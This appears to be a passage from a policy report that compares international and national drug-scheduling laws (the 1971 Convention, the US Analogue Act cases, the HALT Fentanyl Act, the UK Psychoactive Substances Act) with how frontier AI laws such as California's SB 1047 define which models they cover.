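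Bayer's main criticism is that the conference abandoned the "similarity concept" and with it the preventive role of drug treaties. The first half is overstated, because similarity is still one of the two routes, but it is no longer enough by itself. Under the 1961 treaty, WHO could compare a new opioid with morphine and recommend control before anyone sold it. For a new stimulant, the 1971 treaty also requires WHO to produce evidence of a social problem, which usually appears after people have started taking the drug.

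The words "or is likely to be" allow WHO's experts to argue that a drug that closely resembles amphetamine is likely to attract the same abuse, and to recommend control before any of it is seized. However, WHO seems to work mainly from evidence of present use. According to CND Blog's *CND Intersessional* (2024), a WHO official told a UN meeting that its reviewers look for non-medical use, intoxication and seizures, all of which occur only once a drug is in circulation.

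There are reasonable arguments for the stricter test. Most of the drugs at issue in 1971 were medicines that patients were taking, and industrialised countries sold thousands of preparations containing them. Listing one by mistake would have harmed far more people than mistakenly listing an opioid that no company had marketed. The conference added a statement to the preamble that medical and scientific use is "indispensable" and that governments should not unduly restrict it. It also seems fair to ask officials who want to restrict a useful product to show that it does harm. The argument still has supporters, including an American delegate who said at the 2024 meeting that governments could not give scientific evidence less weight in order to act faster.

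This argument is much weaker for a drug with no medical use, because controlling it deprives no patient of treatment. Yet the treaty requires the same evidence for a new hallucinogen from an illicit laboratory as for a common sleeping pill. The drafters could have required proof of harm only where a drug had a recognised medical use. WHO had already graded its recommendations by usefulness, so the information was available.

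The conference also dropped the 1961 rule on convertibility. WHO had proposed controlling lysergic acid and some other precursors, chemicals used to make LSD. *The Convention on Psychotropic Substances* explains that delegates considered precursor control too complex and asked parties only to use their "best endeavours" to supervise such chemicals. Bayer writes that two of them, ergotamine and ergometrine, remained available to illicit manufacturers until a third drug treaty dealt with precursors in 1988.

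### The missing salts

The 1971 schedules had a simpler defect because a technical error had removed the note covering salts. Manufacturers sell many drugs as salts, made by combining the drug with an acid or a base. A patient who takes amphetamine sulphate is taking amphetamine, but the two are different compounds with different names. The 1961 schedules had covered salts with a standard phrase. In 1971 the secretary of the Technical Committee noticed the omission only after the full conference had adopted all four schedules. He asked the conference to restore the note, but it refused, treating the matter as minor.

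Bayer estimates that salts made up about 90 percent of amphetamine and barbiturate compounds. So the treaty, read literally, covered amphetamine but left out most of what people sold as amphetamine.

The correction took years. In August 1973, the UN formally rectified some mistakes in the English text, including errors in chemical formulae. The note on salts instead went through the whole procedure for adding substances. WHO made a recommendation, and the Commission voted by correspondence under a decision of February 1977. The Secretary-General's notice of 6 September 1977, reproduced in *Amendments to the Schedules*, added one sentence to the end of each schedule, extending that schedule to any salt that a listed substance can form.

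Allowing for the usual 180-day delay, the sentence took effect in early March 1978, seven years after the conference and about 18 months after the treaty came into force. The error may have done little practical damage. Parties were free to apply stricter controls than the treaty required, and Bayer cites no shipment that escaped control because of it. But even though everyone who read the schedules could guess what they were supposed to cover, correcting them took a WHO recommendation and a vote.

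The treaty was also unclear about isomers, molecules that have the same atoms in a different arrangement. Many drugs exist in two mirror-image forms, and Bayer complains that nobody could tell which ones the treaty controlled. INCB now prints guidelines on this, which WHO's experts published in 2001. Under them, if an entry's chemical name does not specify a mirror-image form, both are controlled. If it specifies one, the other is not controlled on its own, but a mixture of the two is. A law that names an AI model would need similar rules for compressed and fine-tuned copies.

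### 1,525 new substances

The 1971 Convention's hardest test came from new psychoactive substances, recent drugs that neither it nor the 1961 Convention covered when they appeared. By mid-2012, governments had reported 251 of them to UNODC, more than the 234 substances then under international control. By 6 August 2026, 155 countries and territories had reported a total of 1,525, according to UNODC (2026). They reported 110 of these for the first time in 2025 and 2026.

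That total is cumulative, and UNODC keeps counting a substance after the Commission has listed it. The number on the market in a single year is smaller but also rising. It reached a record 755 in 2024, 30 percent more than in 2023 and almost five times the 2010 figure, according to UNODC's *Overview of New Psychoactive Substances (NPS)*. Of those 755, 118 were new that year, according to UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026*.

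The Commission had listed 79 new psychoactive substances by October 2024. It added five in March 2025, as WHO (2025) announced, and three in March 2026. That makes 87, or just under 6 percent of the 1,525 reported. The percentage makes the system look worse than it is, because many of these drugs soon disappear, and much of the effort of listing them all would go to drugs that are no longer sold. UNODC puts their average life in a national market at less than two years, and it tries to direct WHO's attention to the most harmful, common and persistent ones.

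Drugs that do last can wait years for the Commission to list them. UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) gives the history of the three drugs listed in March 2026. Two were nitazenes, a family of strong synthetic opioids. Laboratories first reported one in 2023 and the other in 2021, about three and five years before they were listed. The third, MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic drug that acts like cannabis, had been on record since 2015 and waited about eleven years. Three cases are too few to establish an average, but each drug waited longer than a typical new substance stays on a national market.

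Most of the wait came before the formal procedure began. WHO's committee reviewed the three drugs in October 2025, according to UNODC, and the Commission voted less than five months later. The Secretary-General sent out the decisions on 29 May 2026. Control began that day for the two nitazenes, which the Commission had placed under the 1961 treaty, and on 25 November for MDMB-FUBINACA, which it had placed under the 1971 treaty.

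These dates only partly support Bayer's criticism. The nitazenes still took years to be listed under the 1961 test, which requires no proof of a public health problem. The stricter 1971 test may explain some of the longer delay for MDMB-FUBINACA, but WHO would also have had little reason to give that drug priority much earlier. Detections of it rose from 5 in 2023 to 18 in 2024, and most of its 113 toxicology cases date from 2024 and 2025.

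Under both treaties, WHO must examine each drug before the Commission can list it, and WHO has not always had the resources to do so. The Transnational Institute, a research group that studies drug policy, reports that WHO was so short of money and staff that its expert committee once went six years without a regular meeting. A different legal test would not have helped during that time, because the committee was not meeting to apply it.

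At the 2024 meeting, one speaker proposed making more use of provisional control, which both treaties mention. This could work under the 1961 treaty but would achieve much less under the 1971 treaty, because the conference that adopted the 1971 treaty removed mandatory provisional control from the Commission's draft.

Listing a drug seems to reduce its spread, though it is hard to say by how much. UNODC (2021) found that, for most of the ten new substances the Commission listed in 2015, fewer countries reported the drug afterwards. Mephedrone, a stimulant, was an exception. But in many cases the decline had begun before the listing, and national bans or the arrival of replacements may explain part of it. Broader definitions do not prevent replacement either. After China controlled nitazenes as a group in July 2025, UNODC saw more detections of orphine analogues, a structurally different family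 of opioids.

### What the treaty did control

The treaty worked much better for the drugs that had prompted it. LSD went into Schedule I, where the rules are in some respects stricter than those for heroin under the 1961 treaty. Only authorised people may use it, and only for scientific or very limited medical purposes in institutions that the government runs or has approved. The treaty also covers all six stimulants that Sweden had tried to list in 1969, five in Schedule II and pipradrol in Schedule IV.

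Governments accepted these listings partly because the new treaty's controls were milder. A drug in Schedule I or II needs an official authorisation each time it crosses a border. A Schedule III drug needs only an exporter's declaration, and a Schedule IV drug needs neither. This answered the old objection that the narcotics rules would overwhelm the trade in ordinary medicines. But Bayer considered the controls on medicines too weak to stop traffickers from diverting shipments, and the UN's Economic and Social Council had to make up for some of this weakness with later resolutions.

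The treaty needed 40 states to join before it could take effect. UN staff hoped this would happen in 1973, but the treaty took effect in August 1976. By 2024, the status record for the United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* showed 184 parties. The schedules have also grown, despite the harder test and the two-thirds vote. In INCB's 2024 edition, Schedule I alone has 33 entries, one more than the whole treaty had in 1971, and Schedule II has grown from six entries to more than sixty.

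## National laws that catch unlisted drugs

Some countries have tried to control new drugs without the listing decision that the treaties require. The United States passed a law in 1986 against drugs that resemble listed ones, and Britain passed one in 2016 against almost any substance that people take to alter their minds. Because both laws apply without a listing decision, courts have had to decide afterwards whether they covered a particular drug.

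### The American test and its missing "and"

Congress wrote the Analogue Act to stop makers of designer drugs. The act treats an unlisted drug as if it were in Schedule I, the strictest of the American lists, provided that somebody means people to consume it. The US Supreme Court quoted the definition in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which FindLaw reproduces. It has three clauses:

1. The drug's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
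2. Its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to such a drug's, or greater.
3. A particular person claims or intends that it will have such an effect.

The only conjunction between the three clauses is an "or" before the third. Read literally, the definition makes a drug an analogue if it meets any one of them. Federal prosecutors argued for that reading in *United States v. Forbes* (1992), in the US District Court for the District of Colorado.

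Judge Babcock rejected it, holding that a drug must have a similar structure and must also meet one of the other two clauses. If a similar effect were enough, he wrote, alcohol and caffeine would be analogues, because in concentrated form they can act much like controlled drugs. He added that relying on a seller's claim alone would cover powdered sugar passed off as cocaine. He also looked at the House bill, which had the same three clauses with an "and" after the first, and at the House report, which gave coffee as an example of something the bill would not cover. The final text dropped the "and", which Babcock found inexplicable.

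Most courts that considered the question have tended towards his reading, though few have argued the point in full. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, in an opinion on FindLaw, found that one other appeals court had required both parts without discussion, one had accepted any single clause without discussion, and one had declined to decide. The Second Circuit assumed that both parts were necessary because the government had not appealed the point. The government accepted the same reading for the purposes of *McFadden*, so the Supreme Court did not have to settle it. *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, still summarised the test as a similar effect "or" a similar composition.

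The dispute over grammar matters because the requirement of similar chemical structure keeps the law from covering coffee. A clause covering AI models of "similar capability" would test only effect, which Babcock thought too broad a test for drugs.

### One molecule and two government chemists

Babcock then found that nobody could apply the test to the drug in this case, alphaethyltryptamine (AET), which Damon Forbes and others were accused of distributing. The pharmaceutical company Upjohn had sold AET as an antidepressant from 1960 and withdrew it after several years because of toxic side effects. It had never been on a schedule, and two chemical manufacturers still sold it to the public without restriction. The defendants had allegedly ordered theirs by post from one of these manufacturers.

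The prosecution said that AET resembled DMT and DET, two hallucinogens in Schedule I. Frank Sapienza, a chemist at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), testified that all three are tryptamines and produce some hallucinogenic and stimulant activity. Roger Ely, another DEA chemist, testified that the structures were not substantially similar. He looked at the part of the molecule that contains nitrogen, which is a primary amine in AET and a tertiary amine in the other two. Two university pharmacologists agreed with Ely's conclusion.

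Both DEA chemists described the molecule correctly but disagreed about which of its features mattered, and the act has no rule for deciding which ones do. Sapienza conceded that reputable scientists disagreed even about how to judge structural similarity. Experts on both sides said that structure has to be judged partly by the drug's effects, so the two halves of the test are less independent than they appear.

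American courts can strike down a criminal law as vague if it fails to warn people what it forbids or leaves police and prosecutors free to enforce it as they please. Babcock dismissed the case because he thought the act failed on both counts when applied to AET. A buyer could not have known beforehand whether AET was an analogue, since the government's own chemists disagreed. The enforcement looked arbitrary too. In 1990 the same prosecutors' office had declined to charge Forbes over AET because of Ely's opinion, and Forbes had obtained the report that said so. Two years later, different prosecutors relied on different chemists to pursue the case, though nothing else had changed.

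He did not strike down the whole act, and his reasons depended on unusual facts. The defendants had not designed a new drug to evade the law, and AET was an old medicine that anyone could order. Elsewhere the vagueness objection has mostly failed. The Eleventh Circuit, in an opinion available on Justia, rejected a challenge from defendants who relied on *Forbes*. The usual reason is that courts judge vagueness on the facts of each case, and a person whose conduct a law plainly covers cannot complain that it is unclear for others. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia quoted this rule in *United States v. Klecker* (2002).

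The act plainly covers some unlisted drugs. In October 1989 Natalie Granberry arranged to sell ten tablets for $100. They contained a chemical that differs from MDA, a Schedule I drug, by a single added hydroxyl group. The chemical was not itself listed, but it was the kind of near copy Congress had in mind, and the Fifth Circuit upheld her conviction in *United States v. Natalie Granberry* (1990).

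AET's later history supports listing. By 2002, according to an opinion in the *Klecker* case on CounselStack, AET was in Schedule I and prosecutors were comparing another drug, AMT, to it. Listing AET settled whether it was covered but started a new argument about which drugs resembled it.

### Leaving it to the jury

When experts disagree and the judge lets the case proceed, the jury has to choose between them. In *United States v. Washam*, an Eighth Circuit case, the question was whether 1,4-butanediol resembled GHB, a sedative known as a date-rape drug. One expert testified that the structures were not substantially similar, but other testimony conflicted with this, and the jury decided that the chemical was an analogue and convicted Washam. Prosecutors have also treated another chemical, GBL, as an analogue of GHB in a case that reached the Eleventh Circuit.

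Babcock had treated disagreement among chemists as a reason to stop a trial, whereas in *Washam* the jury resolved it. But a verdict settles the matter only for that defendant, so the next prosecutor with the same drug has to call experts again, and another jury may side with the other experts. Brisson (2020), in the *Syracuse Law Review*, lists this "battle of the experts" and the ease with which makers adapt their products among the main difficulties of analogue cases. Brisson recommends banning whole classes of synthetic drugs instead. Defendants also still challenge the act as vague. The *Galecki Cert. Petition* (2024) asked the Supreme Court to find it vague as applied to XLR-11, a synthetic drug that acts like cannabis.

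### What a seller has to know

The uncertainty is easier to defend if the law punishes only people who knew what they were doing. Babcock found the Analogue Act vague partly because he believed it had no such requirement. The Supreme Court decided in *McFadden* that the Act does require knowledge.

Stephen McFadden supplied a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia, with powders under names such as "Speed" and "The New Up". The owner paid $15 a gram and charged customers $30 to $70. McFadden compared the powders to cocaine and crystal meth, but many of his labels said the powders were not for human consumption or contained no analogues of certain controlled drugs. At trial he argued that he had not known the law covered them. The judge told the jury that this didn't matter as long as McFadden had knowingly distributed something with effects like a controlled drug's and meant people to consume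 it. The jury convicted him on all nine counts.

The Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's decision to uphold the convictions. It held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They can show either that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. The Court rejected the government's proposal that knowing the drug was illegal under any law would be enough, and McFadden's proposal to allow only the second kind of proof. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the faulty instruction had affected the verdict.

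In *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015), JURIST expected the ruling to make convictions harder. That is plausible, but prosecutors can prove knowledge indirectly. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roberts mentioned as evidence past arrests, concealment and knowledge that customs officers seize the drug. A label that borrows the Analogue Act's wording might also suggest that the seller had read the Act.

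The Court added that a knowledge requirement makes a law less vague, which weakens *Forbes* as a precedent. The requirement would probably have helped Forbes himself because, according to a government report he had, prosecutors did not regard AET as an analogue. But under the second route, a seller might know exactly what a molecule looks like and sincerely agree with Ely that it resembles nothing on the list. It is hard to see how he could "know" of a similarity that federal chemists dispute.

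The act caught obvious copies fairly well. When a drug's similarity was doubtful, the seller had to guess in advance whether the law covered it, and a prosecutor then had to prove both similarity and the seller's knowledge. An AI developer in the seller's position could at least hire its own experts to assess similarity before release.

### Five changes to the fentanyl molecule

Congress eventually stopped relying on the "substantially similar" test for fentanyl. Until February 2018, federal law covered unlisted variants of the drug only as analogues, if at all. The Congressional Research Service reports that, in the DEA's view, this could control the variants less effectively than listing them. On 6 February 2018, the DEA put a whole class of "fentanyl-related substances" into Schedule I for two years, using a power meant for imminent hazards to public safety.

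The DEA could not easily make the order permanent. The class contains thousands of chemicals, and for many of them nobody knows the effects, the risk of abuse or the possible medical uses. The Congressional Research Service thinks this lack of evidence kept the agency from listing the class through its ordinary procedure. Congress, which needs no such evidence to pass a law, extended the temporary order in 2020 and several times afterwards, then made the listing permanent in July 2025.

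The US Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) starts from the fentanyl molecule and describes five kinds of change to it. A chemist might:

- replace the ring at one end with another single ring
- attach certain groups of atoms to that end of the molecule
- attach certain groups to the central ring
- replace the ring on the other side with another aromatic ring
- replace a short chain called the propionyl group with another of the same general type.

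Any compound that results from one or more of these changes is in Schedule I, unless officials have listed it separately. This is still a similarity clause, but Congress decided in advance which similarities count. Two chemists who know the structure of a seized powder should get the same answer when they compare it with the five descriptions. The Attorney General may publish a list of compounds that fit, but a compound missing from the list is still illegal if it meets the definition.

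The class is defined precisely, but it doesn't match the set of dangerous drugs. It includes compounds that have no effect, because the definition doesn't mention effects. Filter's *Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act Into Law* points out that some variants are weaker than fentanyl, although supporters of the act often describe them as more dangerous. The class also leaves out opioids with a different structure, such as the nitazenes, and fentanyl variants with a change other than the five kinds the definition lists. An unsuccessful 2019 bill would have used effect instead of structure, listing every drug that activates the mu opioid receptor, the site in the body where morphine acts.

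The fentanyl class has moved the risk of error from the courtroom to people who handle harmless members of the class. Several bills would have created a quick way to remove a compound found to pose little risk, and one of them would have let courts resentence people convicted over it. Congress included neither provision in the 2025 act, so such a compound stays in Schedule I until the DEA completes its usual procedure for removing it or Congress passes another law. The researchers who would have to discover that a compound is harmless face the strictest registration rules, though the act shortens the process for many of them and lets existing studies continue.

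The penalties are heavy, but the minimum sentences depend on quantity. FEDagent's *HALT Fentanyl Act Signed into Law* quotes President Trump as saying that anyone caught trafficking these drugs would get at least ten years, which overstates the law. The article also reports doubts about how much the law would change, because the class had already been under temporary control for seven years.

### Britain bans an effect

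The UK Parliament's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2016) defines a substance as psychoactive if it can affect a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The act covers every such substance except those on a list of exemptions, which includes medicines and any drug that the older Misuse of Drugs Act already controls. Ministers can add exemptions with Parliament's approval. They can also remove exemptions they have added, but not the original ones.

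Critics expected the law to have absurd results. Barrister Blogger's *The Psychoactive Substances Act is a bad law* (2016) said the definition probably included flowers, incense and air freshener, though it accepted that nobody would prosecute a florist. The more serious complaint was that the government did not seem to know which substances it had made illegal to supply.

Selling flowers is legal because the act's offences are narrower than its definition of a psychoactive substance. A supplier commits an offence only if they know, or are reckless about whether, somebody is likely to consume the substance for its psychoactive effects. Possession for personal use is legal except in prisons and other places of detention. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), which the act required, reported no known harm to trade in exempt products, and ministers had not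 needed to change the exemptions.

The British act is harsher on sellers than American law in one respect. A supplier is guilty if he "ought to know or suspect" that a substance is psychoactive, so honest ignorance is not always a defence. The maximum sentence is seven years.

A broad definition in an AI law would be harder to narrow by the seller's purpose. A shop that sells powder in small bags usually has one use in mind for it, but a developer releases a general-purpose model for thousands of uses, nearly all of them harmless. The developer's purpose is therefore much less useful for deciding which models the law should cover.

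### Laughing gas and whipped cream

The courts had the most trouble with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. People have inhaled it for fun since the late eighteenth century. Doctors and dentists use it as an anaesthetic, and caterers use small canisters of it to whip cream. Most recreational users fill balloons from the same kind of canister.

In late August 2017, judges at Southwark and Taunton Crown Courts ruled that nitrous oxide was a medicine and therefore exempt, and the defendants went free, according to Chemistry World's *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion*. Other courts had already convicted people for supplying it. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government says nitrous oxide is still illegal despite prosecution failures* (2017) quotes the Home Office insisting that the act covered nitrous oxide, but also saying that courts had to decide case by case whether the exemption applied.

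Four convicted men then argued in the Court of Appeal that they too had been dealing in a medicine. One of them, Sonny Chapman, had 13,800 canisters in a storage unit and said they were mostly for his small catering business. In *Chapman & Ors, R v* (2017), the court rejected the argument for all four men because manufacturers had made the canisters for catering, the men intended to supply the gas for recreation, and the gas would not benefit anyone's health. The court accepted that a chemically identical product could be a medicine in other circumstances.

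That ruling did not decide whether nitrous oxide was psychoactive as the act defines the term. David Nutt, a professor of neuropsychopharmacology, had written a paper for the four men arguing that nobody had proved it was. The court refused to consider the paper because it arrived on the eve of the hearing and because the court does not try new questions of fact. The Court of Appeal settled the point in 2018 in another case, *R v Rochester*, more than two years after the act took effect.

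Whether the 2016 act should have covered nitrous oxide depends on what one thinks the act was for. Parliament covered the gas deliberately. But in 2015 the government's own advisers, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, had concluded that it was not harmful enough to list under the older law. The new act could cover it anyway because the act's definition contains no test of harm.

A definition by effect still requires experts. To prosecute, the police need a laboratory to match the substance to a reference sample, evidence from test-tube experiments that it is psychoactive, and usually a statement from an expert witness. If nobody has tested the drug, the police must commission the work themselves. Defendants in several synthetic cannabinoid cases argued that such tests did not prove an effect on people, but the Crown Court judges disagreed. Scottish prosecutions did not begin until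 May 2017, a year late, because Scottish law requires corroboration and the evidence packs were not ready. British experts only have to show that a drug affects the brain, which is easier than deciding how similar two molecules are, as American jurors must. The British courts have so far sided with the prosecution on whether a drug has that effect.

### What happened to shops, users and dealers

The act's clearest success was against open sales. Six months after it took effect, police forces reported that 31 "head shops", which sold drugs as "legal highs", had closed and that 332 retailers had stopped selling them. Many had done so before the act began, partly because of earlier police and trading standards operations. The number of British websites selling the drugs also fell. The National Crime Agency had identified 104 on the ordinary internet, of which 19 were still active when the ban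 began and three by August 2017.

Shops could no longer call their stock legal, and they had an address and a business to lose. In this respect, the companies that build frontier AI models are much more like the shops than like street dealers.

Use of new psychoactive substances fell among adults in England and Wales. In the national crime survey, the share of people aged 16 to 59 who had taken one in the past year fell from 0.7 percent (about 244,000 people) in 2015/16 to 0.4 percent (about 143,000) in 2016/17. Among those aged 16 to 24, it fell from 2.6 to 1.2 percent. The Home Office credits the act with much of this fall because overall drug use did not drop, but the Home Office had no comparison group, since the ban covered the whole country at once. The survey also misses most homeless people and prisoners. Nitrous oxide use hardly changed, at 2.3 percent in 2013/14 and 2.4 percent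 in 2016/17. Use among schoolchildren in England did not change significantly.

Some of the trade moved to the street. People working with the homeless in Manchester saw dealers appear near former head shops almost as soon as the ban began. In the crime survey, the share of users who had last bought from a shop fell from 25 to 13 percent, while the share who had bought from a stranger rose from 2 to 8 percent. The later figures also include buyers of nitrous oxide, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Crew, a Scottish drugs charity, also reported that the price of synthetic cannabinoids had risen from £7 to £12 a gram over three years.

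Deaths moved in opposite directions in different parts of the country.

| | Year before the act | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths involving new substances, England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
| Deaths involving new substances, Scotland | 125 | 304 |
| Scottish deaths involving etizolam | 100 | 259 |

The English and Welsh numbers are too small to show a trend. In Scotland, deaths involving etizolam, a sedative related to Valium, account for most of the increase. Most of the people who died had also taken other drugs such as heroin or methadone. The act covered etizolam from its first day, so the deaths did not result from a gap in the law. The act also made possession in prisons a crime, yet the number of adults in treatment for new substances in English prisons and other secure settings rose by a third, from 3,609 to 4,816.

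The Home Office concluded in its review that the act had achieved most of its main aims. *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by Transform, a charity that campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, describes the same review as an admission of extensive failure. Transform is right about street dealing and children, but too negative about homeless users, for whom the evidence was mixed. In a small survey in Exeter, the share of homeless users who took the drugs regularly fell from 61 to 25 percent within seven months. The Home Office's conclusion fits recreational users and shops much better than the people most at risk.

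### Does listing always trail the market?

Supporters of both laws say that a list is worse, because it can only name drugs that somebody has already found. The policing minister Mike Penning promised in 2015 that the British act would end a "game of cat and mouse" in which new drugs appeared faster than the government could ban them. Left Foot Forward quoted him in *Remember ministers said a blanket ban on anything psychoactive would solve the legal high problem* (2018) to mock the promise. Others without a political stake describe the problem the same way. In *Chapman*, the Court of Appeal called the listing process cumbersome and said it encouraged producers to change their drugs slightly to stay ahead. According to a guide for lawyers on the UK Police Law Blog, a law based on specific substances "simply cannot keep up".

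Lists are slow to catch new drugs, as the years-long waits under the treaties also suggest, but the Home Office found that Britain's broader law had not stopped new ones from appearing. Its early warning system identified eight new substances in Britain in 2016/17, the same number as the year before. These numbers are small and come from a changing sample, and a Welsh testing service found fewer kinds of new drugs after the ban, 73 compared with 128. The Home Office suggested two reasons why new drugs kept arriving. Makers sell worldwide, so they still gain by avoiding other countries' lists. They also gain by staying off the British list, because the older British law carries heavier penalties. In 2017 the average prison sentence for possessing an unlisted drug with intent to supply was 10 months, while averages for supply offences involving listed drugs ranged from 15 to 45 months, depending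 on the drug's class.

Britain also kept listing drugs. It added a new generation of synthetic cannabinoids to the Misuse of Drugs Act in December 2016, 29 more drugs in June 2017 and another in November 2017. The broad act covered a drug while officials gathered evidence, and listing then brought heavier penalties and made possession a crime. Selling the drug is illegal in the meantime, which answers much of the complaint about delay.

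The two laws sometimes conflicted. In December 2016 the Advisory Council recommended a temporary listing for etizolam, the drug behind most of the rise in Scottish deaths. The minister refused, because a temporary listing would have taken the drug out of the 2016 act and made it legal to possess in prison. Etizolam did not get a permanent listing until June 2017.

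## California's "similar performance" clause and the state laws that followed

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to assess and limit the risk that a model would help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered models above a compute threshold, and also models that could be expected to perform about as well. By early June the bill no longer contained this similarity clause, and the governor vetoed the bill in September. None of the three states that have since passed laws on frontier models has included a similar clause.

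### What the May 2024 text covered

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes California's definition of a covered model. A model qualified if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" than a model trained in 2024 using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Performance was to be judged by the benchmarks "commonly used" to measure the general performance of leading models.

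The drafters added the "similar performance" clause to "future-proof" the bill against better algorithms, which would gradually leave a fixed threshold covering too few models. The Biden order had the same threshold but no such clause.

The clause compared models with the best of 2024, so it would eventually have covered ordinary models. Suppose that by 2028 a developer could reach the 2024 standard with 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The clause would then cover every model above 10<sup>25</sup>, even if the leading models used a hundred times as much. Fixing the year therefore protects against underinclusion but makes overinclusion worse. Legislators may not have settled on a fixed year early. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March version, reports that the words "in 2024" had stayed in the definition by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove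 them from one paragraph. The May text still used them to set the standard of comparison.

Developers also had no released model to compare a new one with. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) put the training compute of the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the threshold. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, names Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model to pass that threshold. The chemists who disagreed about AET could at least examine DMT. A developer reading SB 1047 in May 2024 would have had to estimate its own future model's performance and compare it with an estimate for a model nobody had released.

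The words "reasonably be expected" were probably unavoidable, because the bill imposed duties before training began, when there was no model to test. But they make the clause narrower than the phrase "similar capability" suggests. Read strictly, the clause requires the amount of computing power to justify the expectation, so it works like a compute threshold that falls as algorithms improve. A model that performed surprisingly well might have escaped the clause, because nobody could reasonably have expected that performance. It is also unclear how the clause would have treated distilled models.

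The bill named no benchmarks, so the test could stay current as the field changed. But a model can match the standard in mathematics and fall short in programming, and the bill had no rule for weighing one result against another. It also did not specify how close a score had to be to count as "similar". The benchmarks were meant to measure general performance, which is only loosely related to the mass-casualty risks the bill addressed.

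The clause applied automatically, so a developer that misjudged its own model could have faced a lawsuit from the Attorney General. The penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Courts have mostly rejected vagueness challenges to the Analogue Act, so the clause might well have survived one, but that would not have made clear to developers which models it covered.

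An agency could have helped by publishing each year the amount of compute that met the test. *Legal Considerations* explains that if a federal law used the same wording without expressly giving an agency this power, developers could challenge any figure the agency set. Since 2024, federal courts have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

### From "or" to "and"

Industry groups, including the Chamber of Progress, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed SB 1047. *Legal Considerations* attributes the later amendments to complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, a general objection to the bill. The Chamber of Commerce arguments that the Assembly committee quotes concern provisions other than the similarity clause. One of these provisions let a developer claim an exemption by showing, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous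 capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer would have to train the model to find out. The similarity clause had a milder form of this problem, because it required a developer to predict a model's performance but not to prove that the model was safe.

By 5 June the bill had a different second condition. A model now had to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing. The law blog Inside Global Tech describes the cost floor as a way to exclude small companies' models. To reassure critics, the Assembly committee stressed that the amount was part of the definition and that only the legislature could change it.

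The change also made one of the campaign's claims true. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, from a website promoting the bill, says that the bill covers models above the threshold "and other models with similar capabilities", and that these would cost over $100 million to train. The May text didn't guarantee this, since a developer with better algorithms might have matched the 2024 standard for much less and still been covered.

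Four invented models show the effect of the two conditions:

| Model | Training operations | Training cost | Meets the 2024 standard? | May text ("or") | Final text ("and") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $150 million | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| B | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $30 million | Yes | Covered | Not covered |
| C | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $60 million | Yes | Covered | Not covered |
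| D | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $10 million | No | Not covered | Not covered |

Adding a condition to the compute threshold with "or" can only increase the number of models covered, while adding it with "and" can only reduce it. Judge Babcock faced the same choice with the Analogue Act, and he read an "and" into it so that the Act would not cover coffee.

Model B is the kind of efficient model that the similarity clause was written to cover. Model C is from a later year, when computing power is cheaper. If algorithms have improved by then, C is probably more capable than A, but the final text covers only A. The $100 million floor made no practical difference in 2024, because any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost more than that. It would have begun to exempt models as prices fell.

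The Assembly committee saw that the threshold might become too high or too low. A model trained on 10<sup>25</sup> operations might one day be dangerous, while models at 10<sup>26</sup> might prove harmless and overload the regulator with paperwork. The committee responded by letting a state agency reset the compute thresholds from 2027. The agency could not change the cost floor, so even if it had lowered the compute threshold enough to include model B, the law would still not have covered B.

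Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two members of the Institute for Law & AI, say in their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that the final bill's definition could be updated only for inflation. But the bill text their institute quotes gives an agency power over the compute thresholds, so their criticism is right only about the cost floor.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to an online encyclopedia. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous or more so.

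The governor faulted the bill for considering only a model's size and cost. This objection fit the final text better than the May text, whose similarity clause would have covered some smaller models. The legislature had removed that clause after complaints that the bill would burden innovation. Keeping it would have met the governor's objection only partly, because it tested general performance, and a small model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at everything else would still have been exempt. There is also little reason to think that keeping the clause would have saved the bill, since the industry groups had many other complaints.

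### One definition in three states

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and replaced with an amended version in March 2026. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

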